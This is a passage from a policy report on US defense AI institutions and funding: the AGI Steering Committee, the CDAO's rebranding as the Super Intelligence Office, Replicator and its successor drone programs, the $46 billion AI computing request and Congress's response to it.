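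The committee must assess how American adversaries are likely to develop and use AI, including "any pursuit" of AGI, and then propose defenses. Congress did not name China, but Basumallik and colleagues think China is probably the main concern. The word "any" leaves open whether a rival is pursuing AGI at all. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that China does not yet appear bent on a race to AGI, and an honest official assessment could support or undermine that claim. But the department writing the assessment would also receive much of the money if its findings were alarming.

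To address risk, the committee must draft ethical and technical guardrails, preserve human decision-making as far as practical, and consider how people could override an advanced system. These duties cover some of the same dangers that people raise when they frame AI as a shared threat, but Congress asked the committee to treat those dangers as problems inside the American military. None of the committee's duties involves discussing them with another country.

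Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025) records an earlier proposal, from July 2025, for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". People with different worries could support such a committee. ARI, an advocacy group that wants safeguards on AI, counts the final version as a success in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee and suggested that it focus on competition with China.

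As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed or had met. The Pentagon did not have to announce either fact, so the committee may have been working quietly. Congress gave it no staff or budget and required only quarterly meetings and a report by January 31, 2027. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of that report. Basumallik and colleagues warn that busy senior members may hand the work to subordinates who write just enough to satisfy Congress. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

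The same act gave the CDAO a second job that conflicts with its first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the secretary must create a team, led by the CDAO, to set standards for the performance, testing, security and ethics of AI models. The team has until June 2027 to finish its framework and until January 2028 to assess the major systems already in use. Under Hegseth's rule, the CDAO is meant to deploy new models within 30 days, so it could put many generations of models into service before the framework for assessing them is finished.

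### From CDAO to Super Intelligence Office

On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, following a September 29 executive order in which Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their official language. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the order gives the new term the same meaning as the existing legal definition of AI. Other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, also changed the titles of their chief AI officers.

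Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. In *'Super Intelligence'*, Croxton (2026) described the president's choice of name as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Terrill (2026) wrote in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts called the name more aspirational than accurate.

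The office's mission stayed the same after it was renamed. The CDAO had said its job was to speed up the department's adoption of data, analytics and AI. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) describes the office's job as getting "SI tools" to troops "at speed and scale". The office still supports Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, the successor to part of Advana, and its contracts and partnerships continue.

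The office now discloses less about who runs it, however. Its old website listed the directors of its main programs and the deputies for each area of its work, while the new one names only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andrew Mapes. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm in late November who was running the Maven program. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that this "isn't a minor detail". The reported terms of Trump's order did not require the office to remove names from its website.

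The new name is good evidence that the Pentagon obeys the president and that the White House wants to describe AI in terms of dominance. Vincent reports that Trump and his staff presented the term as a commitment to accelerate the technology and counter adversaries. The office's staff did not choose the name, and civilian departments adopted the same vocabulary, so it is poor evidence of what the staff believe. The name also does not mean that the office has started trying to build superintelligence.

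Stanley adopted the new language, saying the office would "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority". Under the order's definition of "Super Intelligence", he was promising only to use AI. A Chinese analyst who did not know the definition could reasonably conclude that the Pentagon had opened an office to win a race to superintelligence.

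## Replicator and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator in a speech on August 28, 2023, and gave China as the reason for it. The Pentagon would field thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) quotes her as saying they would help the United States overcome the Chinese military's advantage in "more ships, more missiles, more forces". None of the Pentagon's earlier AI programs had started with so explicit a focus on China, and Hicks had not mentioned the country in the memos that founded the CDAO.

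Hicks wanted *attritable systems*, meaning drones and other uncrewed systems cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. Thousands of small drones spread out the combat power that an aircraft carrier concentrates in one place, which makes them harder to find and destroy. They can also favor their side in what planners call the cost exchange, because an enemy that shoots down a cheap drone with an expensive interceptor missile spends more than the drone cost. Officials said the Pentagon would keep its carriers and bombers and use these systems to supplement them.

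Replicator was modeled on Ukraine's use of drones against a larger Russian force. Observers estimated that Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month. Hicks justified the program by the threat from China, although the evidence that it might work came from Ukraine's war with Russia.

### How the Pentagon chose and bought the drones

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, explained the process to Congress in October 2023, according to the transcript in the House Armed Services Committee's *Can It Work?* (2024).

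1. Military commanders, above all those at Indo-Pacific Command, described a problem they faced in their region.
2. A Pentagon steering group and a working group under it decided which problems to solve first.
3. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, proposed products and bought them.
4. DIU handed the vehicles to the armed services, which had to make them work together.

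To meet the deadline, officials had to buy systems that companies could already make. William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told the same hearing that a major weapons program normally takes about eight years to win approval and funding, and another eleven to deliver anything usable.

Officials confirmed only a few of their choices. One was AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, which circles until its operator finds a target and then dives into it. Others were the Altius-600 and Ghost-X drones from the start-up Anduril and the C-100 from Performance Drone Works. Officials reportedly also picked an Anduril underwater vehicle. Hicks said the Pentagon would reveal more "at a time and place and manner of our choosing".

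Replicator's AI was mainly in the software for coordinating these machines. The Pentagon chose seven companies to supply software for autonomy and command and control. One possible result was swarming, in which drones coordinate among themselves to carry out a mission, but the Congressional Research Service thought this would probably require further advances in AI, communications networks or both.

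Clark considered this integration the biggest challenge and thought Replicator was not really addressing it. The software in each vehicle had to work with a command system and the networks linking them, even as tactics changed. DIU was used to buying products rather than integrating them, and the services had a poor record of combining their systems. Clark suggested that the government control the interfaces and let companies write their own software to fit, much as Apple does with iPhone apps. New Pentagon rules on autonomous weapons would add to the work, because commanders had to be able to decide whether a system used lethal force.

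In September 2024, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin added a second phase to Replicator to defend against small drones. His successor, Pete Hegseth, moved that work to the new Joint Interagency Task Force 401 in August 2025, and the Pentagon announced the first purchase in January 2026. Almost any enemy can buy small drones, so the case for this phase depended less on China than the case for the first.

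### Paying for a program that needed no new money

Representative Dale Strong recalled at the hearing that officials at first said they could carry out Replicator without additional funding or legal authority. The Pentagon then asked to shift $300 million of fiscal 2023 money from other uses and secured $200 million in fiscal 2024 appropriations, for a total of about $500 million. It requested another $500 million for 2025.

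The first claim was technically true, since shifting $300 million did not increase the defense budget, but the money had to come from other programs. Some observers worried that Replicator would take funds from long-range anti-ship missiles and other weapons that Indo-Pacific Command also wanted for a war with China.

### A hearing that accepted the threat and questioned the plan

Representative Mike Gallagher, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, shared Hicks's view of China. He wanted the United States to move "heaven and earth" to deter an attack on Taiwan, and said several times that he wanted Replicator to work. But he complained that two months after her speech, Congress and the companies that might build the drones still had no details.

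Gallagher also said that if the secretary of defense could push only one project through the bureaucracy in 18 months, it should be long-range missiles, whose value in the Pacific was already clear. He feared that the money for drones would come out of funding for munitions. Greenwalt and Paul Scharre of CNAS agreed that it should not. Clark would have given up a few missiles for drones, because he thought drones would confront China with a problem it had not planned for.

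Other members questioned the schedule. Strong, an Alabama Republican, said that the Pentagon was "not exactly known for being speedy". Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, planned to ask the Pentagon for a chart comparing how fast Ukraine and Replicator delivered new drones to soldiers. Scharre warned that Replicator would compare poorly with Ukraine even if it met every goal, because Ukraine was regularly fielding tens of thousands of drones.

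Clark also objected to the strategy itself. He argued that the United States should not try to match China's numbers, because China would be fighting close to home and could produce targets more cheaply than American forces could hit them. He wanted drones that commanders could combine in unexpected ways, so that Chinese planners could not be sure their plans would work.

The supply chain was another weakness, because the United States was trying to offset China's advantage in numbers with products that depended partly on Chinese factories. Greenwalt had talked to American drone makers whose parts came from countries that were not allies. Gallagher cited an industry association's estimate that Chinese companies made more than 90 percent of consumer drones.

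Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat, asked whether simply announcing Replicator might deter China. Clark thought an announcement could reduce Chinese leaders' confidence for a while, but only if real systems followed. To show that the Chinese military watches such displays, Scharre recalled that the Pentagon had once demonstrated a swarm of a hundred drones at China Lake, California, and that China demonstrated its own not long afterward. His example also suggests that a display meant to deter China can prompt it to build the same thing.

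None of the members who spoke disputed that China was the threat to plan for. That gave Hicks little advantage in a dispute over money, because supporters of missiles could cite China too.

### Hundreds instead of thousands

By the summer of 2025 the Pentagon had fielded hundreds of systems, according to a former defense official cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon kept most details secret, so outsiders cannot check the number. DroneXL (2026) reports that Pentagon leaders moved Replicator to Special Operations Command late that year after it struggled to meet its targets. The *Wall Street Journal* had revealed a series of test failures in September.

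Critics had predicted much of this. Greenwalt told the 2023 hearing that the ordinary purchasing system could not meet such a schedule, and that Replicator would fail unless it worked outside that system. Clark said industry was not ready because the Pentagon had spent so little on uncrewed systems that companies were waiting for real demand before building factories. Some potential suppliers called the Pentagon's approach "very disorganized and confusing". Another concern was that a drone that works well across a front line in Ukraine may not have the range for the western Pacific or cope with its weather. In July 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general announced an investigation into such questions.

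Supporters had some reasonable answers. Hundreds of systems in two years is fast compared with an eleven-year program. Scharre had argued in 2023 that Replicator was valuable partly because it was clearing a path "through institutional red tape", and officials had also wanted it to build up American drone manufacturing. The military also spent all of fiscal 2025 under a stopgap funding law, which may have made it harder to expand a young program. Still, Hicks had promised large numbers, and a few hundred drones could do very little to offset China's ships and missiles.

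### A request 240 times larger

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), Replicator's successor, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group for fiscal 2027, about 242 times as much. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports this as a 24,070 percent increase. Bloomberg, as quoted by DroneXL, called the increase the largest one-year boost "of any defense program or office".

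Only $1 billion of this was discretionary money, though that alone would have more than quadrupled DAWG's budget. The other $53.6 billion, or 98 percent, was mandatory money that Congress would have to grant through reconciliation as part of a $350 billion defense package.

The 242-fold comparison exaggerates the growth in drone spending. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion combined "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, training and maintenance, so at least some of it would pay for work that other offices previously funded. DAWG's request was about four times the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomy and AI systems in fiscal 2026, a rough alternative baseline because most of that money was for uncrewed vehicles. The official's "all" was also an overstatement, because the Pentagon's total request for drones and defenses against them was close to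 $74 billion, according to the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts (2026).

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $53.6 billion, which it labels "Drone Dominance", into five parts.

| Purpose | Amount | Share | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying systems | $16.85 billion | 31% | Uncrewed vehicles for air, land, the sea surface and underwater, in numbers that encourage companies to expand |
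| Defense against drones | $14.4 billion | 27% | Interceptors and other protection, including at more than 250 sites |
| Logistics | $13.53 billion | 25% | Leased sites, thousands of container platforms and commercial transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | 8% | Software and controls that let many systems work together |
| People and training | $4.32 billion | 8% | Operators, planners, exercises and upkeep |

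Officials cited "lessons learned from recent conflicts" in their unclassified explanation of this money and did not mention China, but they said more information was available at a higher classification. The logistics money would pay for keeping drones supplied while an enemy attacks the supply lines. That would be essential in the Pacific, but also useful elsewhere.

Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, said the department was relying on reconciliation because it would give more freedom over when to spend the money, because the increase was "kind of a one time plus up", and because the technology was changing quickly. He described DAWG as a "pathfinder" whose staff worked alongside companies, testing drones and the software that coordinates them. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney added that the Pentagon did not plan to choose one design and buy it forever.

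Hurst's reasons also show a risk for DAWG. Hicks had justified Replicator by citing a long-term military competition, but DAWG would get most of its money as a one-time sum. Its managers would then have to ask Congress for more money to operate and replace what they had bought.

### What Congress did with the request

Four committees had dealt with DAWG's budget by late November 2026.

| Committee | Action in 2026 | Money for DAWG |
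|---|---|---|
| House Armed Services | Reported its bill in June; the full House passed an amended version in July | $1 billion, as requested |
| Senate Armed Services | Reported its bill in June | $1 billion, with limits on its use until the Pentagon submits overdue reports |
| House Appropriations | Reported its bill in June | $1 billion, plus $1.4 billion for Task Force 401 |
| Senate Appropriations | Released its bill in November | An additional $3 billion, plus an additional $2 billion for Task Force 401 |

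Congress handles mandatory money in separate legislation, so the first three committees were not rejecting the other $53.6 billion. The Senate Armed Services Committee was not punishing DAWG for Replicator's record either. Its bill would also limit Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon sends Congress reports that earlier laws required, according to the Congressional Research Service.

But several legislators disliked the method. At an April hearing cited by the Congressional Research Service, Representative Ken Calvert, chair of the House defense appropriations subcommittee, told Air Force officials that their most important needs belonged in the regular budget or a supplemental spending bill. In June, as Novelly reported in *‘A terrible risk’* (2026), Senate appropriators cast doubt on the chances of another reconciliation bill for defense.

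The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) offered a partial solution when it released its last five spending bills on November 16. Across the whole defense budget, senators moved nearly $69 billion from the mandatory request into the regular bill. The committee's *Defense, 2027* says the extra $3 billion for DAWG would "build more of these necessary drone efforts into the base budget". If that comes on top of the $1 billion requested, the total would be about $4 billion, nearly 18 times what DAWG received in 2026 but only about 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted.

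Senators also spread the additional drone and counter-drone money across the armed services. They wanted more drones but not necessarily a much larger central office to buy them.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* explains the senators' objection to one-time funding. Companies need steady orders before they will build factories, and reconciliation funds do not continue automatically when Congress passes a stopgap bill. Almost a year after Congress enacted the previous reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of its funds. The senators agreed with the Pentagon about the threat but not about how to fund the response. They named China first among the adversaries that the budget had to address, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea.

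### From a working group to a military command

The Pentagon was giving drones a more permanent place in its organization, even though the money remained uncertain. On June 29, 2026, Hegseth put one new office in charge of nearly all drone and counter-drone programs, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar*. Three weeks earlier, the Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed going further, with a bill that would allow a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, equal in rank to Central Command.

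Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops*). He named the project to establish the command after the 1415 Battle of Agincourt, where English archers defeated a larger and better-armored French army. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) notes that France went on to win the war.

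The memo, dated November 30, calls for the command to begin limited operations by October 1, 2027, and for the Pentagon to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7. It tasks the command with "winning the cost exchange", which was also central to Replicator. Owen West, who took leave as head of DIU to run the project, signed the memo with one other official. They did not name a rival in the mission statement Vincent quotes.

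A new combatant command requires legislation, although West and his deputy wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reported in October that the command's start-up funds were to come from the same uncertain source, a reconciliation bill.

If the command survives, it could become a stronger constituency for drones than Replicator was. It would have a four-star commander, and under the memo the services must create career fields for robotics. Officers in those fields would want more drones whether the likely enemy was China, Russia or Iran. A permanent command would also give companies a lasting customer, a point Inside Government Contracts made in May about an earlier, smaller version of the plan.

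### Whether failure helped the case for money

Replicator missed its target in August 2025. Eight months later, the Pentagon requested a larger budget increase for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group than for any other program. The failure led to Replicator losing its place in the organization, but it did not make the department less ambitious. Hegseth's team could treat Replicator as the previous administration's program and present the new spending as its own initiative.

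The shortfall may even have supported the argument for a larger sum. Clark had said in 2023 that companies would not expand without more orders, and the biggest item in the 2027 request is meant partly to signal that those orders will come. China also still had the advantage in mass that Hicks had described, because Replicator fielded too few drones to reduce it. An official could say that Replicator failed because it was too small. But when Hurst and Whitney presented the request, they talked about fast-changing technology and flexible funding instead of making that argument.

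Congress was more cautious. Its committees supported an increase, but none came close to approving the full amount in its regular bill. Their published objections were more about one-time funding and missing reports than about Replicator's results. The wars in Ukraine and Iran probably did more to build support for the drone budget than those results did, because officials could point to weapons already in use.

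Very little of this money concerns frontier AI. The closest item is the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy. It covers "intent-based tasking", where an operator states a goal instead of steering each vehicle. Language models might help with that, but much of the work is on control software and interfaces. Even if all of it went to frontier models, that would be about 8 percent of the $53.6 billion. The rest would go to vehicles, interceptors, containers and people.

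DAWG's managers therefore have a large stake in military competition but almost none in which country builds superintelligence first. They could do most of their work with existing AI, provided American factories can make enough drones. The Pentagon requested its money for AI computing separately, in another line of the same mandatory package.

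## The $46 billion request for military AI computing

The Pentagon's request for AI computing was almost as large as its request for drones. In April 2026 it asked Congress for $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", meaning data centers and the specialized computers inside them. It also requested $2.4 billion for a classified effort, "AI-Enabled Deterrence", and $0.5 billion for the Pace-Setting Projects Pete Hegseth had announced in January. These items totaled $48.9 billion, or 14 percent of the $350 billion in mandatory funding the Pentagon hoped to get through reconciliation.

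### Totals that measure different things

The clearest figure for Pentagon AI spending before 2019 is Allen's estimate of about $70 million for the start of Project Maven, which is a single program. Later figures are broader, but each covers different spending. The broadest count of 2027 AI funding that excludes the drones comes from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

| Fiscal year | Amount | What it counts | Whose figure |
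|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $89 million | Budget of the Joint AI Center alone | GAO |
| 2020 | $927 million (request) | Military AI and machine learning | FedScoop |
| 2020 | $4 billion (request) | Research and development involving AI | Bloomberg Government |
| 2022 | $874 million (request) | AI development, with some AI spending left out | GAO |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion (request) | AI work across the department | C4ISRNET |
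| 2026 | $13.4 billion (request) | AI and autonomy, mostly uncrewed vehicles; only $200 million specifically for AI and automation | The Pentagon |
| 2027 | $48.9 billion (request) | Computing, classified AI and the Pace-Setting Projects; mandatory money only | Department of War |
| 2027 | $58.5 billion (request) | AI and the networks that connect sensors, weapons and commanders | Greenberg Traurig |
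| 2027 | $102.5 billion (request) | AI and drones; mandatory money only | Department of War |

The growth rate depends heavily on which figures are compared. The $48.9 billion is about 12 times Bloomberg Government's figure for 2020 and about 53 times FedScoop's figure for the same year. It is less than 4 times the whole 2026 line for AI and autonomy, but about 245 times the part of that line meant specifically for AI. The $102.5 billion is probably the fairest figure to compare with the whole 2026 line, since both include drones, and it is nearly eight times as large.

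Estimates of total AI spending depend on whether they include self-steering drones and AI inside larger products, such as an aircraft's maintenance software. Secrecy makes the total even less certain. For example, officials wrote only that the $2.4 billion for AI-Enabled Deterrence would "accelerate disruptive capabilities". Greenberg Traurig describes the $46 billion as a multi-year investment, so comparing it with one year's spending exaggerates the growth.

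Publications have given three different figures for the computing request. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* describes a $4.2 billion program that had received no funding in 2025 or 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal". Both amounts are part of the $46.0 billion. In the Department of War's budget tables, the $29.5 billion is for equipment under the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The $4.2 billion is for equipment at the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks and would also receive $12.3 billion for operation and maintenance.

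### What the money would buy

At present the Pentagon owns scattered clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. Different offices bought them as they needed them. Officials want to replace this arrangement with a shared system that has several parts:

- new data centers at multiple sites, hardened against attack and secure enough for the most sensitive intelligence
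- a first fleet of GPUs and AI supercomputers to fill them
- regional computing centers in the United States and abroad, some of them next to the combatant commands
- smaller computers in containers that troops can take into the field
- payments for some facilities that contractors would own and operate

Because of the last item, the term "sovereign" is less strict than it sounds. Defence Blog took it to mean computing that the government "owns and controls outright", but officials described a hybrid system with government-owned computers at its center. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the new computers would support AI across the whole federal government, not just the military.

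### A longer commitment to large models

Earlier AI programs did not commit the Pentagon to large models long term. Maven's first team built its own small clusters to train software that recognized 38 classes of objects. The Joint AI Center's helicopter software needed repair records more than supercomputers. Even after the CDAO signed agreements with four frontier AI companies in 2025, the Pentagon could have ended its commitment by placing no more orders.

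A data center is much harder to abandon. It needs electricity, cooling, guards and technicians every year, and its chips become outdated long before the building does. The Pentagon could use the GPUs for other work, such as simulating combat or recognizing objects in images. But $46 billion of computing makes sense mainly if officials expect very many people and AI agents to use large models every day. The popularity of GenAI.mil gives them some reason to expect that, and Cameron Stanley, the CDAO's chief, said in September that he was worried about having too much AI for the available computers.

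Officials also wrote that the regional centers would support "a strategic training core". Training, the process of building a model from data, takes far more computing power than answering a single user's question. The phrase could mean that the Pentagon plans to train its own large models, or only that it would adjust commercial models using secret data. The second reading fits better with Hegseth's strategy, which relies on companies to develop frontier models. If the first is right, the Pentagon would itself develop frontier AI, and its managers would have a much more direct stake in a race.

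The sum is large enough to take that possibility seriously, but the companies would still be far ahead. By Stanley's figures, American firms spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, almost nine times the request. The Pentagon would also still need those firms' permission to run their models on its machines, so more computers would not help much if a supplier refused.

### Mostly an argument about efficiency

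Officials justified the $46 billion request largely as good management. They wrote that buying disconnected GPU clusters was "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable", and that a shared system would end duplication and increase the government's buying power. They also wanted to build an "enduring strategic advantage" but did not say over whom.

Officials mentioned a rival only when they explained the $0.5 billion for the Pace-Setting Projects, which they said would help the department "stay ahead of our adversaries". Those projects, which account for about 1 percent of the AI money, would use AI in cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance. Officials did not name China in their public explanation of any of the AI money. They may have different reasons for the classified $2.4 billion.

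The efficiency argument does not depend on China having an AI program. It justifies combining the clusters, which might save money, but it does not explain why the Pentagon needs $46 billion of new capacity. To justify that amount, officials would have to show how much computing the department expects to use or how much a rival has. The Department of War's public overview of the request includes neither figure. Stanley came closest a few weeks later, when he told a House subcommittee how much the Chinese state had invested in energy and computing for AI.

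The people requesting the money made little public use of rivalry with China as an argument. The official who spoke to DefenseScoop cited the White House's AI Action Plan instead. That plan presents AI as a contest, so rivalry may still explain why the White House wanted the computers. Others mentioned China more readily. Defence Blog called the timing of the request "inseparable from the competitive context" and warned that a Pentagon without its own secure computers would accept a disadvantage in any major war.

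### Reconciliation loses support

The Pentagon had reason to think reconciliation would work again. In July 2025 Congress had used it to grant more than $150 billion for defense. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025) counted $113.3 billion of mandatory money toward the 2026 budget, about 12 percent of the total. The share doubled to 24 percent in the 2027 request.

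The White House budget office saw a political advantage in this method because it let Republicans raise spending on the president's priorities without giving Democrats money for theirs in return, according to Breaking Defense's *Here’s what’s at risk if the Pentagon’s $350B reconciliation gambit fails* (2026). Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, had said that officials also chose it for one-time increases. Building a data center is a one-time expense, but much of the $12.3 billion for operation and maintenance would presumably recur. The White House has published no plans for reconciliation money after 2027, so the regular budget would eventually have to cover those costs.

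By May the plan was in trouble. Congress had started work on a second reconciliation bill, but it was for immigration enforcement and the White House ballroom, so the defense money would have to wait for a possible third bill. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, hoped Congress would approve the defense money in November, after the midterm elections. Representative Don Bacon, another Republican, supported the spending but was "a little worried" that some conservative members of his party would block it. He thought the ordinary budget process would win more support because it would include Democrats.

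In June, Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, told Air Force and Space Force leaders that relying on a third reconciliation bill was "taking a terrible risk". Mitch McConnell, who chairs its defense panel, thought it safe to conclude that there would be no such bill (Defense One, *‘A terrible risk’: Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill*, 2026). Senior staff of the House Armed Services Committee were still confident that the money would come. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that House Republican leaders expected a bill closer to $87 billion than to $350 billion, and that some members doubted whether the Pentagon had spent or accounted for all of the previous year's money. The $46 billion computing request would take up more than half of an $87 billion bill.

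### The House bill

The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) provided $1.072 trillion in discretionary money. It met in full the Pentagon's discretionary requests for the two other big initiatives in the mandatory package, with $1 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and $0.4 billion for Golden Dome, President Trump's missile shield. But the Pentagon had requested no discretionary money for the AI Arsenal. In September the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed $29.5 billion for it in the mandatory column and left every other column blank.

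Nobody had asked the House committee to pay for the computers, so it did not reject them. But legislators can increase the funding for a program that has even a small line in the regular budget, and the AI Arsenal had no such line.

Two other parts of the bill concerned AI. One would require scrutiny of data centers proposed for military bases, as Picon (2026) reported in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*. That would presumably apply to any new Pentagon data centers on bases. According to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the other would let Hegseth cut $1 billion across the department on the expectation that AI tools would save money, which they called a "false assumption". If their description is fair, the bill included savings from AI but no money for the computers the Pentagon wanted to run it on.

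Betty McCollum, the senior Democrat on the defense subcommittee, objected to the bill as a whole. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes her as saying that more than a trillion dollars for defense would not keep Americans safe if it came at the expense of students, the future workforce and diplomacy. She was questioning the size of the defense budget, not spending on computing in particular.

### A supplemental request with no line for AI software

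On June 24, 2026, the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency money, mainly because of the war with Iran. About $67.1 billion of it was for defense, including $21 billion to replace munitions and $17.3 billion for the cost of operations. The request had no dedicated line for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail about what that would buy.

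In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, an article for the military affairs website War on the Rocks, Lackey (2026) asked Congress to add such a line. Earlier that month President Trump had issued an executive order and a national security memorandum that told agencies to adopt AI faster. Lackey argued that agencies could not do so without money. Military commands buy most of their AI software from operation and maintenance funds, which also pay for training and repairs, and the war had drained those funds. The Navy was already cutting exercises and flight hours.

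Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to several combatant commands, as the article discloses. The budget problem it describes exists regardless of that interest, because commanders with too little money do have to choose between software and training. But a commander might reasonably choose training, and a separate budget line would protect companies like Onebrief from that choice, which is a reason to hesitate over creating one.

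Lackey also wrote that investors in defense technology companies expect returns, and that most of these companies need government contracts to earn them. The companies and their investors therefore form a constituency outside the government for military AI spending. Like the Pentagon's budget officials, Lackey could argue for the money by pointing to the president's orders, without relying on a race with China.

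### What the Senate committee saved

In November the Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into its regular bill. The largest sums it identified went to weapons.

| Program | Mandatory request | Senate committee's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year munitions contracts | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion |
| Golden Dome | $17.5 billion | $9.4 billion |
| F-35 fighter | About $13.0 billion | $5.7 billion |
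| Drones and defense against drones | $53.6 billion | $5 billion |
| AI computing | $46.0 billion | Not among the sums identified |

AI computing is also missing from the priorities listed at the start of the committee's explanatory statement, which include munitions, drones, missile defense and ships. The senators wrote that the list was not complete, so the bill may contain some computing money under another heading, but probably not much. If all the sums in the table came out of the $69 billion, about $8 billion remains, less than a fifth of the computing request.

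The committee's total was within about $25 million of the administration's regular request. It added $92 billion for its own priorities, so it had to cut or delay a similar amount elsewhere, partly by paying for several ships in installments. A senator who wanted to add $46 billion for computers would have had to remove the same amount from other programs.

Senators provided only part of what the president wanted even for Golden Dome, one of his favorite projects, and warned that depending on reconciliation "threatens" its success, according to *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026). McConnell said in the Senate Appropriations Committee's announcement that deterring America's adversaries was "a project bigger than one-time surges of cash".

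A few days later Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen". Five months earlier, his committee's staff had been confident of the full amount. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports that Rogers thought a smaller bill might be possible, to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget. A bill with that purpose would probably include little money for data centers.

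### A large request is weak evidence of power

The $46 billion is about 124 times what the CDAO requested for its main research line in 2025. The budget tables list the money under the Defense Information Systems Agency and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The CDAO is part of the Office of the Secretary, but the tables do not name it. Officials also traced the idea to the White House's plan. The size of the request shows that AI computing had strong support in the executive branch, but not that the Pentagon's AI offices created this support or had become very powerful.

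Congress's response is better evidence, and it suggests that these offices have little power over legislators. When senators had to choose which parts of the mandatory request to save, they saved almost all of the munitions contracts. Missile makers have factories, workers and existing contracts, and a war had just used up many of their missiles. The proposed data centers had none of these advantages. Senators may also have thought that the military could keep renting computers from private companies, whereas it cannot rent interceptors.

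The rivalry with China helped to justify a large defense budget, but it did not help the computing request. Supporters of missiles, ships and fighters could all cite the same threat, so the rivalry gave senators no reason to put GPUs ahead of missiles.

Hurst has said that the Pentagon will look for another way to get the money if reconciliation fails, so it may ask for the computers again in its fiscal 2028 request. Officials justified the first request mainly on grounds of efficiency. If they talk much more about China the next time, and China's computing power has not changed much by then, the need for money would be the most likely reason for the new emphasis.

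## AI work in the intelligence agencies

The United States has 18 intelligence agencies, including the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the geospatial agency that took over part of Project Maven. They buy and use AI much as the Pentagon does. But they also tell the president and Congress how good China's AI is and what Chinese leaders plan to do with it. Congress funds them partly to deal with the threats they describe.

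Legislators can check a Pentagon official's claims about China against the intelligence agencies' reports, but they have much less to check those reports against, and the public has even less.

### What the founders said

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, released its AI strategy on January 16, 2019, according to C4ISRNET's *How the intel community could use machines and AI* (2019). The main reason it gave in *The AIM Initiative* was that the agencies had too much data. Dan Coats, then the director, wanted to close "the gap between decisions and data collection". The head of the geospatial agency had estimated that if collection kept growing at the same rate, the country would need more than 8 million people to examine its images by 2037.

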